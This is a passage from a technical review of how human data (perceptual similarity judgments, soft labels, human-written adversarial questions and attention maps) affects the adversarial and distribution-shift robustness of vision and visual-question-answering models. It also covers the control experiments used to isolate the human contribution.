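No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have added a trained output layer to encoders tuned on NIGHTS or AligNet and tested the resulting image classifiers with AutoAttack. Hoak and colleagues noted in 2025 that research on alignment with people had not systematically examined robustness to attack. The AligNet networks would be easy to test this way because Muttenthaler and colleagues have published the parameters. The results for NIGHTS-tuned CLIP suggest that accuracy under attack would be close to zero without adversarial training.

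### Adversarial training within a perceptual distance

Adversarial training of a classifier can also use a perceptual metric to limit how much the attacker may change an image. Pixel norms are a poor measure of how visible a change is. For example, shifting a detailed texture sideways by a fraction of a pixel can change many colour values without anyone noticing, and a classifier trained against ℓ_∞ perturbations may have no protection against such a shift.

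Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the pixel norm in adversarial training with an LPIPS distance:

minimise over the parameters: the average of [ max over x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε of L(x̃, y) ]

d(x, x̃) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖_2

Here φ(x) is the list of a network's rescaled responses to image x at several layers. They called the method perceptual adversarial training (PAT).

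PAT's distance is not fitted to human judgments. The standard LPIPS multiplies each channel by a weight learned from BAPPS, but Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out, partly to avoid needing such data. In one version of PAT, φ comes from a fixed AlexNet trained to classify images. In the other, "self-bounded" version, φ comes from the classifier being trained, so the distance changes during training. Human judgments still give a reason to choose this distance, because they had shown that raw network features make a good metric.

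The inner maximisation is harder than for a pixel norm, because nobody has a simple formula for the nearest image inside an LPIPS ball. The researchers' strongest attack turns the limit into a penalty and maximises

max over i ≠ y of (z_i − z_y) − λ·max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

The first part of the attack's objective measures how far the highest-scoring wrong category is ahead of the correct one. The penalty is zero within the budget and grows steadily outside it. The full attack searches for a good penalty weight λ and moves the final image back inside the budget. PAT uses a faster version without these two steps, so some of its training images lie slightly outside the budget.

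### Do people notice the perturbations?

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested whether their distance predicts what people notice by applying the same-or-different test from BAPPS to adversarial examples. They used seven kinds of attack at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 image pairs. To check that people were paying attention, they included some identical pairs, and people called only 4.1% of those different.

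Across the attacks, the average AlexNet-based distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. Distances from an ordinary ResNet-50 did almost as well, and even distances from an untrained network predicted people's answers better than the ℓ_2 norm.

This fills part of the gap left by the similarity datasets, because the images people judged were real adversarial examples. But the correlation compares averages for whole attacks, so it shows that the distance can rank attacks by visibility, not that it predicts whether a person will notice a particular perturbation. The metric can also be attacked. As the tests of DreamSim and *R-LPIPS* show, a faint pixel change can move an image far in a network's feature space. A change that a person can't see can therefore fall outside PAT's budget, so training never covers it.

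### Accuracy on attacks not seen in training

The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of the ImageNet categories, and tested them against five attacks. These were ℓ_∞ and ℓ_2 perturbations (both tested with AutoAttack), small spatial distortions, consistent shifts of colour, and changes to the image's JPEG-compressed form. They used the human study to choose strengths at which the attacks were about equally visible. An image counts towards "all five" only if the classifier withstands every attack on it.

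| Training | Unmodified | ℓ_∞ | ℓ_2 | JPEG | Spatial | Colour | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ_∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ_2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
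| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

PAT did not train on any of these attacks, yet its accuracy against all five was more than double the best achieved by training with a pixel norm. The AlexNet version did this without losing accuracy on unmodified images relative to ℓ_2 training. ℓ_∞ training is still the better defense against ℓ_∞ perturbations alone.

On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues also had enough compute to train directly on every attack in the test, using whichever raised the loss most. The resulting model had 21.4% accuracy against all the attacks combined, compared with 21.9% for self-bounded PAT, which took about a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version of PAT reached 27.8%, but its accuracy on unmodified images was only 71.6%, while the self-bounded version's was 82.4%.

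The advantage comes from limiting perturbations by LPIPS distance instead of pixel norm. Equally visible perturbations of different kinds have widely varying pixel norms but similar LPIPS distances, so one moderate LPIPS limit can cover them all. However, matching human perception more closely did not consistently make models more robust. The AlexNet-based distance matched human judgments best, but the self-bounded version did better on ImageNet-100.

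PAT is also far from robust to attacks within its own perturbation budget. The researchers' strongest perceptual attack reduced the best ImageNet-100 classifier to 2.4% accuracy and the best CIFAR-10 classifier to 9.8%. Comparing PAT with and without the BAPPS weights would show directly whether fitted human judgments improve robustness. *R-LPIPS* proposes a related experiment for future work, in which its more robust metric would define the training budget.

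### Soft labels from many people

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, put human judgments directly into a classifier's labels. They asked 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into its ten categories, with each person classifying 200 images. After excluding 14 people who failed attention checks, they had 511,400 answers, or about 51 per image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives each image the full spread of answers as a "soft" label. If 60% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 40% a dog, the soft label is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and the loss becomes

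L = −Σ_c p_human(c) log p_c

This loss is lowest when the network gives the same probabilities as people. Training on the single label "cat" would instead push the network towards giving "cat" a probability of 1.

For the attack test, the researchers took networks of eight architectures already trained on the normal CIFAR-10 training set and trained them further on CIFAR-10H images, with either the human soft labels or the standard single labels. Both groups were trained on the same additional images, so the comparison isolates the effect of the labels.

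The main attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step of PGD that uses the full ℓ_∞ budget, here 4/255. The table starts with the architectures whose accuracy improved most with human labels. Arrows point from the result with single labels to the result with human labels.

| Architecture | Loss under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, preactivation | 6.3 → 2.6 | 17% → 29% |
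| Wide ResNet | 4.1 → 2.2 | 24% → 35% |
| ResNet | 6.1 → 3.1 | 15% → 23% |
| DenseNet | 6.9 → 3.0 | 17% → 19% |
| VGG | 7.9 → 4.1 | 7% → 8% |
| Shake-Shake | 4.0 → 2.1 | 39% → 39% |
| ResNeXt | 4.2 → 2.7 | 25% → 24% |
| PyramidNet | 5.7 → 2.8 | 22% → 19% |

Human labels halved the average loss under attack, from 5.65 to about 2.8, but raised average accuracy only from 21% to 25%. The loss is misleading here because soft labels make a network less confident, which lowers the loss on its mistakes even if an attack causes just as many. A loss of 5.65 corresponds to a probability of 0.4% for the correct category and a loss of 2.8 to about 6%, and the network gets the image wrong in both cases.

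Peterson and colleagues also ran PGD with the same budget. It reduced accuracy to 0% for networks trained on single labels and 1% for those trained on human labels. Because the loss rose more slowly with human labels, they concluded that these networks take much more effort to attack. But at 1% accuracy, human labels provided little practical protection.

The networks did slightly better on natural distribution shift. In a separate experiment without the earlier training, human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On a set of less typical animals and objects, such as a zebra in the "horse" class, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%.

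### Soft labels without people

A gain under FGSM is poor evidence that human labels made a network robust, because soft labels made without human judgments can also produce good results against weak attacks. Label smoothing, for example, takes a little probability from the correct category and spreads it over the others. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that this generally improves robustness to FGSM and several other attacks. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that larger attack steps, random restarts and different starting points break much of this protection. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) traced a similar effect to gradient masking in networks that combine label smoothing with adversarial training.

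*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) compared CIFAR-10H labels with artificial ones. It changed the labels of 900 training images, nearly all of them ambiguous, and measured the loss under FGSM at the same budget. The loss averaged 15.5 with single labels, 10.2 with uniform labels that contained no human judgments, and 8.8 with CIFAR-10H labels. Uniform labels therefore produced most of the improvement, and the averages are too uncertain to establish that CIFAR-10H labels did better. The researchers also tried PGD but omitted the unstable results.

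The effect may be small partly because people rarely disagree about these images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), which used CIFAR-10H to study classifiers' errors, not to train them, gave more than 80% of the images an uncertainty score below 0.1. For most of the dataset, a human soft label is therefore almost the same as the standard label. Nobody seems to have published an AutoAttack test of networks trained on CIFAR-10H, but their accuracy under PGD is already 1%, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

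## Examples that people write to make models fail

People can also look for images or questions that a particular model gets wrong, whereas importance maps, similarity judgments and soft labels add information about images that somebody else picked. Choosing examples this way can make an ordinary label more informative. For example, if a network relies on fur to recognise cats and calls a fur hat a cat, a person can add that picture to the training data with the label "hat", and training then discourages the network from relying on fur.

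*Trick Me If You Can* (2018) proposed this for questions in text. Its question writers see the model's predictions and edit a question until the model fails but people can still answer. The full cycle has four steps:

1. A person tries an input and sees the model's answer. If the answer is right, the person tries something else. The choice of input reflects what people think is reasonable to ask, plus a guess about what the model doesn't understand.
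2. The person decides whether the answer is wrong, which makes human understanding the standard of correctness.
3. Other people check that decision and give answers of their own. Researchers drop inputs on which there is too little agreement, so the data reflect shared judgments.
4. The researchers retrain the model and use the new version in the next round. This step adds no human information by itself, but people's next attempts adapt to whatever the model has learned.

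Training still uses an ordinary loss on correct answers. People express their prior through the inputs they choose, and they don't mark which part of the image the network should use.

### Two collections of questions about images

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question such as "How many cats are in the image?" and gives a short answer. By 2021 the best models were nearly as accurate as people on the standard dataset, VQA v2, and two groups independently asked people to find questions that these models would still get wrong.

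For *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), Sheng, Singh and colleagues used Dynabench, a web platform for collecting data against live models. Paid workers asked questions about COCO photographs until they fooled the model that won the 2020 VQA Challenge or had made ten attempts. Two other people then checked that the model's answer was wrong and that the question needed the image and could be answered from it. A third person broke ties. Ten more people answered each question that passed. Workers asked 75,669 questions, of which 28,522 made it into the dataset. Each success took about five attempts and four minutes.

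*Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2021) collected questions in three rounds and retrained the models between rounds. Each question went to one of three models at random, so that workers would not just learn one model's quirks. Workers had up to five attempts per image and wrote 243,000 questions about 37,900 images. Other people's answers confirmed that 38.1% of the questions had fooled the model. On average, workers needed fewer than two attempts per image.

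These are the accuracies that Sheng and colleagues measured on ordinary questions and on their own:

| Who answers | VQA v2 | Human-Adversarial VQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 91.2% |
| The model that workers attacked | 73.6% | 10.3% |
| The same architecture, trained again | 71.4% | 26.6% |
| VisualBERT | 70.4% | 28.7% |
| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.7% | 33.5% |
| BERT, which sees only the question | 39.5% | 26.9% |

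The 10.3% follows from the selection, as with ImageNet-A, because every question had to fool that model. (It isn't zero because VQA scoring gives partial credit for matching only one or two of the ten human answers. On questions with unanimous answers, the model scored about 0.1%.)

Training the same architecture again with a different random seed gave 26.6%, so workers had partly found weaknesses specific to one set of trained weights. Sheng and colleagues note that the difference may also arise because they used some of the new questions to choose the best version of every other model, which they could not do for the model under attack.

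The retrained copy still fell from 71.4% to 26.6%, and selection is a much less likely explanation for that drop. Some of the drop comes from the mix of question types. Questions with a number as the answer make up 42% of this dataset and 12% of VQA v2, and yes-or-no questions are less than half as common as in VQA v2. People agreed on the answers more than they did for ordinary questions, so the questions are not simply ambiguous. The models seem to have gained very little from the images, because BERT did about as well as most of them without seeing any.

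The questions in *Adversarial VQA* were also hard for a model that workers never attacked. This older architecture scored 19.7% on the final test questions, and UNITER-B, one of the models under attack, scored 18.8%. In their supplement, Li and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 78% by comparing one person's answer with those of nine others.

### Training on the questions

Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 5,123 of their questions. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose from 28.7% to 33.1% for VisualBERT and from 27.4% to 32.9% for ViLBERT, a similar model. Li and colleagues trained on far more questions, about 142,000, but the gain was about the same. UNITER-B's accuracy rose from 18.8% to 24.1%, and its accuracy on the ordinary questions in VQA v2 stayed at 72.7%. The training closed less than a tenth of the gap between the models and people.

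Part of this gain may have little to do with vision. Li and colleagues trained a version of UNITER-B that never saw the images, and it still improved by 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the round, compared with 3.1 to 7.0 for the normal version. A model can learn from the questions alone that, for example, "two" is a poor guess when someone is trying to fool it. Neither group trained a comparison model on the same number of new questions written without a model in the loop, so it is unclear how much the search for failures contributed.

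Retraining did not make the models noticeably harder to fool. Workers needed 1.6 attempts per image in the first round, 1.5 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The workers had also learned, and their questions changed. In a sample from each round, the share of counting questions rose from 23% to 30% and then 35%, and the share of questions about how objects relate to each other rose from 8% to 28%.

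Training on the first round raised UNITER-B's accuracy on first-round test questions from 17.9% to 22.9%, but its accuracy on second-round questions fell from 18.6% to 17.4%. The second-round questions had all fooled models already trained on the first round. This biased the test against such models, so the drop does not prove that the training completely failed to generalise.

Tests from other projects don't have this problem, and the gains on them were about one point. Accuracy rose from 64.6% to 65.4% on reworded questions and from 54.5% to 55.1% on logical combinations of questions. The share of answers that flipped when the image was edited fell from 40.0% to 38.4% on one test and did not change on another.

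### Searching for groups of failures

A single odd question gives a developer little to act on. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built a tool called AdaVision that helps people find whole groups of similar failures, such as stop signs partly covered by snow. It works as follows:

1. The user types a description, such as "stop sign".
2. CLIP finds matching pictures in a collection of five billion web images, and the model under test processes them.
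3. The user marks a few results as correct, wrong or off topic.
4. The next search combines the description with up to three of the marked pictures, preferably failures, and so returns more pictures like those that fooled the model.
5. After exploring a group, the user can ask GPT-3, a language model, for related descriptions to try.

The program does most of the searching, and the user decides what counts as an error and whether the failures have something in common that a person would recognise.

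Gao and colleagues gave 40 people with some training in machine learning 15 to 20 minutes per session to test an image classifier, an object detector or a captioning model. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with a version that searched by description alone. The classifier was ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer with 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Users found that it tended to label pictures of kitchen counters as microwaves and pictures containing a witch's hat as cauldrons.

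A group found with AdaVision might just be a few pictures that the model happened to get wrong. To check, the researchers collected 50 new images for each of 30 groups, covering six categories such as bananas and brooms. ViT-H/14 failed on 28.5% of them, compared with 1.3% of pictures found with a plain description of the category. Two versions of Domino, a program that clusters a model's errors automatically, produced groups with failure rates of 8.6% and 7.3%, even after the researchers had removed many descriptions that made no sense. ResNet-50, which no user had tested, failed on 56.9% of the images in the AdaVision groups and on 15.7% of the plain ones. The two networks therefore share the weaknesses that these groups describe.

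Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on only 600 images, 20 from each group. They also fine-tuned a second copy on 600 images found with plain descriptions of the same categories, a control that the VQA studies lack.

| Test images | Before | After 600 plain images | After 600 images from the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the groups | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same groups, from a Google search | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
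| Contrasting groups | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| Five shifted test sets, the six categories | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Five shifted test sets, all categories | 77.7% | 78.0% | 78.2% |

The contrasting groups show whether a model fixed an error merely by avoiding a label. ViT-H/14 often mistook lemons beside a cup of tea for consommé, and it could have eliminated this error by never answering "consommé" again. Accuracy on pictures of consommé and the other contrasting groups did not fall, so the model had not fixed the error this way.

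In the control, plain images alone produced more than half of the improvement on the groups and about two-thirds of it on the shifted test sets, which include ImageNet-A and sets of sketches and other renditions. The human search for failures added 8.7 percentage points on the groups and 1.9 on the six categories in the shifted sets. This is a clear gain in robustness to natural shifts from a few hours of work, but it barely extends beyond the categories that people tested.

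### Updated model, fixed model or no model

None of these vision studies shows whether it matters that people face a live model, or one that keeps improving, but a study of text does. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a given paragraph. It used only ten paragraphs so that the model could improve quickly from round to round.

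Three groups of workers wrote 550 sentences per round. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. For the final test, the researchers and other specialists wrote about 1,000 examples without using a model, so the test didn't favour any group, unlike a test made of questions that had fooled a model.

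For the first four rounds, the sentences written without a model were the best training data. Their benefit then levelled off, while the adversarial sentences kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's sentences reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on sentences written without a model, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. Training on sentences written against the fixed model gave results in between.

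Wallace and colleagues attribute the advantage to variety. People who faced an improving model wrote longer, more complex sentences that resembled each other less, and the answers were harder to guess without reading the paragraph.

This may explain some of the disappointing results with images. *Adversarial VQA* stopped after three rounds, when ordinary data still worked better in the text study. Its questions were also spread over tens of thousands of images, whereas each paragraph in the text study received about 700 usable sentences. The comparison is only an analogy, since nobody seems to have run 20 rounds with images.

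The text study also suggests limits that more rounds might not remove. When the researchers trained a different language model on the same three datasets, the adversarial data's advantage over ordinary data shrank to about 16% fewer errors (85.8% accuracy against 83.1%), because the sentences were partly specific to the model that workers were trying to fool. On two established test sets with other paragraphs, all three datasets gave about the same accuracy, and none improved on the starting model.

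### Human-written tests of recent models

Recent collections of such examples for vision-language models serve mainly as tests. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) built *Blind-Spots-Bench* by asking students in a graduate course in October 2025 for questions that seemed easy to people but that the leading chatbots got wrong. After cleaning, 235 questions remained, about 43 of which include an image as input. For *WorldBench*, Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) chose 2,000 varied images, from crabs to shopping websites, and wrote a four-option question about each. They revised every question until at least one of three or four leading models got it wrong.

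| Model | Blind-Spots-Bench, questions with images | WorldBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% | 64.0% |

Both papers tested models available by mid-2026, so the best current scores are probably higher. Gemini's accuracy on the students' image questions rose by 31 percentage points between versions 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, several times the gain that either VQA study got from training on its own questions. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of six or seven points, which is too small to explain the rise. Selection may explain some of the rise, because the next model will often correctly answer a question that an earlier one got wrong by chance.

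Being one of the models that question writers tried to fool mattered much less in WorldBench than in the 2021 datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of those models and still came first. WorldBench also had a less strict rule, accepting a question if at least one of the models failed.

The gap between the models and people is harder to judge. Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure human accuracy and that their questions may be biased towards the weaknesses of the two chatbots the students mostly used. Yin and colleagues describe their questions as intuitive for people but don't list a human score beside the models' results. Counting objects is a common failure in both collections, as it was in 2021. The best model answered 57% of the students' 21 counting questions correctly.

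### Why people do not find pixel attacks

People and programs are good at finding different kinds of failure. Li and colleagues compared their workers with programs that reword existing questions to change a model's answer. TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, tried about 40 versions per question and succeeded on 1.4% of them. Workers needed 1.6 attempts and fooled the model with 38.1% of their questions. The programs also often changed the correct answer, for example by replacing "window" with "skylight".

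Algorithms are better than people at finding faint pixel changes that make a model fail, because people cannot compute the input gradient or see the resulting change. People therefore search among questions and photographs that make sense to them, and the failures they collect involve counting, reading, unusual settings and misleading backgrounds.

Training on examples that people write to make models fail doesn't constrain a network's behaviour on perturbed images, so there is little reason to expect it to make the network robust to attacks. The same is true of training on similarity judgments of natural photographs. The two VQA studies and the AdaVision study don't report accuracy under optimised pixel perturbations after training on failures that people found, so the expectation is untested for these examples.

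Both VQA studies also tested whether adversarial training helps with human-written questions, and it raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. VILLA is a version of UNITER whose training adds optimised perturbations to the model's internal representations of images and words. On the questions of Sheng and colleagues, the smaller VILLA scored 25.1% and the UNITER model of the same size scored 25.2%. On those of Li and colleagues, VILLA scored 19.7% and UNITER 18.8%, rising to 26.1% and 24.1% after both had trained on the new questions.

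### What the examples cost

Writers needed nearly four minutes for each question that fooled the model, so the questions in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* took about 1,800 hours to write. That excludes the time of the people who checked each question (at least two) and the ten who answered it. Adversarial training, by comparison, needs no human labour. In the text study, each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial sentences better value, because ordinary ones had almost stopped improving the model by the later rounds.

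AdaVision took much less human work, because people only had to mark search results and a few hundred images were enough to fix 30 groups of failures. It works less well for specialised pictures such as medical scans, which the web collection covers poorly. For detection and captioning, someone would also have to supply the correct boxes or captions before retraining.

Another way to save money is to replace the people with a model. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a larger "teacher" model writes questions aimed at the known weaknesses of a small vision-language model, grades the answers and updates the list of weaknesses for the next round. People contribute only indirectly, through the reference questions and answers given to the teacher and the human data it was trained on. The teacher can fail on the same questions as its student. If the best models still miscount objects in photographs, some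 of their counting questions will come with wrong answers, and without human checkers those errors can end up in the list of weaknesses.

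## Control experiments that replace the human data

A network trained on human data may improve for reasons other than the information people provided. The training also adds a term to the loss and runs for extra steps, and it often includes new images or a stronger network to copy. Any of these can change accuracy or robustness. To measure how much the human information contributed, researchers need to train a second network with everything except that information.

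The most direct control for importance maps is to shuffle them, so that each training image keeps its label but gets a map that players painted for a different image. This preserves the maps' smoothness, the size of the areas they mark and their tendency to favour the centre, and removes only the match between map and image. Researchers can also coarsen the maps, replace them with the output of a program that outlines objects, or drop them and keep the rest of the training recipe.

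Suppose a network scores 70% with ordinary training, 73% with shuffled attention maps and 75% with the maps as people painted them. Only two of the five points gained over ordinary training depend on what people painted. If outlines generated by a program also gave 75%, the same gain would not require human maps.

A control can also be too easy to beat. Random answers to odd-one-out questions contradict each other, and training a network to fit them may erase useful knowledge it already had. The most informative control is therefore the best substitute for the human data that can be produced without people, with its settings tuned just as carefully.

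### Boxes in place of ClickMe maps

Linsley and colleagues ran two controls on their attention module, GALA. In the first, they replaced each ClickMe map with a rectangle just large enough to cover it, and trained the module on the rectangles.

| Training of GALA | Top-1 error, ClickMe images | Agreement with ClickMe maps | Top-1 error, all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 53.9% | 64% | 27.28% |
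| Boxes | 58.1% | 76% | 27.24% |
| ClickMe maps | 49.3% | 89% | 26.17% |

On the ClickMe images, the boxes raised the error by 4.2 percentage points, while the real maps lowered it by 4.6. Adding a loss on attention therefore doesn't produce the gain by itself. The boxes also brought the network's attention closer to the human maps, so better agreement with those maps doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

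The boxes in this control are derived from the ClickMe maps, so the control coarsens the human data without removing them. Boxes are also poor targets because they train the model to attend equally to everything inside them, including corners that contain only background. The experiment shows that the detail in the maps matters, but a comparison with object outlines or shuffled maps would have been a stricter test.

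In the second control, Linsley and colleagues left out the attention module and trained the features of an ordinary ResNet-50 to match the maps. Top-1 error fell by 2.4 percentage points, but top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only if the correct category is not in the network's top five choices, rose from 40.7% to 41.4%. They concluded that using the maps this way did not help.

Agreement with people also fell, so a closer match to the maps can't explain the lower top-1 error. The improvement may be due to chance or to a general effect of the extra loss. An effect of that size would be about half the improvement GALA got from the maps, although the result with boxes suggests that not every target helps GALA.

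### Random regions in visual question answering

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found a case where the content of the human data made almost no difference. They examined methods that train a question-answering model to rely on the image regions people consider relevant to the question. These methods had produced large gains on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. For example, if most bananas were yellow in the training questions and green in the test questions, a model that ignored the picture and always answered "yellow" would do well in training and badly in the test.

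When Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human-annotated regions with irrelevant or random ones, accuracy improved by a similar amount. They attribute the improvement to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss stops the model from fitting the training answers too closely. On VQA-CP, anything that reduces the model's tendency to answer "yellow" helps, wherever the model looks. In support, they proposed a simpler penalty that uses no human annotations and came close to the best published results.

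The ClickMe result doesn't contradict this. The ClickMe test images come from the same source as the training images, so the shortcuts a network learns in training remain useful, and a loss that merely disrupts them should not help. Relying on those shortcuts lowers accuracy on VQA-CP and on many tests of natural-shift robustness, which makes a random or shuffled control especially important in natural-shift tests.

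Sarch and colleagues' control with fixations from unrelated images is less informative because there was no gain to explain. Imitating every fixation lowered accuracy whether or not the fixations belonged to the image.

### Saliency maps as a red herring

When human maps improve a network, the improvement may not come from focusing the network on the right part of the image. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) tested this on tasks, including medical imaging, in which a network can learn from misleading features that predict the label only in the training images. The study compared several ways of training a network to ignore everything outside a mask that marked the relevant region.

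These methods improved accuracy when the test images differed from the training images. But the methods that moved the saliency maps furthest into the marked region did not reliably improve accuracy the most. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. For example, if one hospital's scanner gives every X-ray slightly higher contrast, the misleading signal is inside the lungs as well as outside them, and no mask can separate it from signs of disease.

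Saliency maps may be an unreliable measure of what a network uses. Piland and colleagues moved most of their networks' activation maps to the edges of the image by training on false maps. A weak relation between saliency and accuracy might therefore reflect poor measurement. The masking test by Salamatian and colleagues avoids this problem by hiding parts of the image, so it is better evidence that training on human attention can make a model depend more on the regions people looked at.

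### AligNet without the human answers

For similarity judgments, Muttenthaler and colleagues ran a nearly ideal control called UnAligNet. Its students learn from the same teacher network by the same procedure as in AligNet, but the teacher is not first fitted to human odd-one-out answers.

The linear transform fitted to the THINGS answers is the opposite case, since it uses human answers but no teacher. The table gives the correlation between each network's picture similarities and those measured by having people arrange pictures on a screen.

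| Network | Original | Teacher, no human answers | Human answers, no teacher | Both (AligNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| ViT-L | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| DINOv1 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| CapPa | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

More than half of ViT-B's gain appears without any human answers, compared with about an eighth of DINOv2's. The networks trained on very large image collections (CapPa, SigLIP and DINOv2) gained little from the teacher alone, and the linear transform accounted for almost all of their improvement. The two classifiers trained on ImageNet labels needed both the teacher and the transform.

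Before fitting, the teacher's correlation with these judgments is only 0.23. All seven students trained without human answers did better, so they gained something that neither the teacher's similarities nor people supplied directly. The choice of triplets is a likely source, because drawing them from clusters emphasizes groups more than the teacher's raw similarities do.

On the Levels dataset, human answers improved ViT-B's accuracy more on coarse triplets than on fine ones. Coarse accuracy rose from 36.1% to 56.2% without human answers and to 67.7% with them. Fine accuracy rose from 46.0% to 57.0% without them and to 60.0% with them, so nearly four-fifths of the gain on fine triplets came without human data. This makes sense, because the THINGS answers mostly concern broad differences. DINOv2 became worse at all three levels when it copied the teacher without human answers, falling from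 57.4% to 49.4% on coarse triplets, but it improved at all three with AligNet.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also collected human ratings for 200 pairs of images on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed. Both images in each pair came from the same ImageNet category. AligNet gave half of the pairs much higher similarity scores than UnAligNet did, and the other half much lower scores. The 49 participants rated how similar the images were in content, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's scores and −0.12 with UnAligNet's, and every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet scored higher than UnAligNet did. UnAligNet seemed to separate images by colour or style.

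Instructing people to ignore superficial visual features favoured AligNet somewhat, and the pairs were extreme cases. Still, the result is good evidence that the human answers changed how the network arranges images within a category.

### How much of the robustness gain is human?

Adding human answers should improve a network's agreement with people, but it is less obvious that it should improve accuracy on other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the networks on learning from one example per category, and AligNet's advantage over UnAligNet was much smaller than its advantage over the original networks. They attribute the improvement largely to the teacher and the training method. The human answers added a small but fairly consistent and statistically significant gain.

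The same comparison would show how much of AligNet's robustness to natural shifts, including its average gain of 5.6 percentage points on ImageNet-A, comes from the human data. But Muttenthaler and colleagues report ImageNet-A and BREEDS results only before and after the full AligNet training. If ImageNet-A follows the pattern of one-example learning, the human data accounts for little of the ImageNet-A gain. ImageNet-A and one-example learning both require a network to name exact categories, and a strong teacher can help with that whether or not it has learned from human answers.

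The supplement makes an indirect argument about BREEDS, which tests broad classes on unfamiliar subtypes. The teacher's own network improved when trained as a student, and some students did better than the teacher on one of the four benchmarks. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the human answers matter more here than the teacher.

This argument is weak, because students trained without human answers also surpassed their teacher in agreement with people. The supplement reports a similar result for how ViT-B rearranged its images. AligNet moved different kinds of thing within a broad group, such as two species of bird, closer together relative to images from different groups. The shift was about 1.15 standard deviations of the changes in distance, and it was still about 0.73 without human answers.

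This sort of grouping helps on BREEDS, so UnAligNet would probably produce part of the gain. It might produce less than those figures imply, since it also pushed images of the same narrow category apart. The UnAligNet networks are already trained, so filling this gap would only require testing them.

### Human judgments or generated images?

Tuning on NIGHTS introduces a network trained on photographs to both human judgments and generated images, and either could change its performance. SynCLR helps to separate the two because it had already been trained on generated images. Tuning still helped and harmed it in much the same way as the other networks, so the researchers attribute the changes to the human judgments.

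The tuning also involved extra training and a new loss. These can't explain the gains in counting and finding clothes, because tuning on triplets made from ImageNet labels involved both and had little effect.

A network trained on NIGHTS might learn to notice differences in pose, layout and number of objects from any sensible labels, not just human ones. To test this, researchers could keep the NIGHTS pictures but have an untuned network choose which of the two variations is more similar to the reference image. Croce and colleagues found that untuned CLIP makes the same choice as people on 87.2% of NIGHTS triplets, so its labels would differ from the human ones on only about one triplet in eight. If the two sets of labels produced equal gains, those gains would be due mostly to the design of the pictures.

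### Which gains have a control

The table lists the closest control experiment for each of the main gains from human data. The last column describes how much of the gain appeared without the human content or with a coarser version of it.

| Reported gain | Closest control | Gain under the control |
|---|---|---|
| GALA with ClickMe maps, accuracy | Boxes around the maps | None |
| Human-marked regions, accuracy on VQA-CP | Irrelevant or random regions | Similar |
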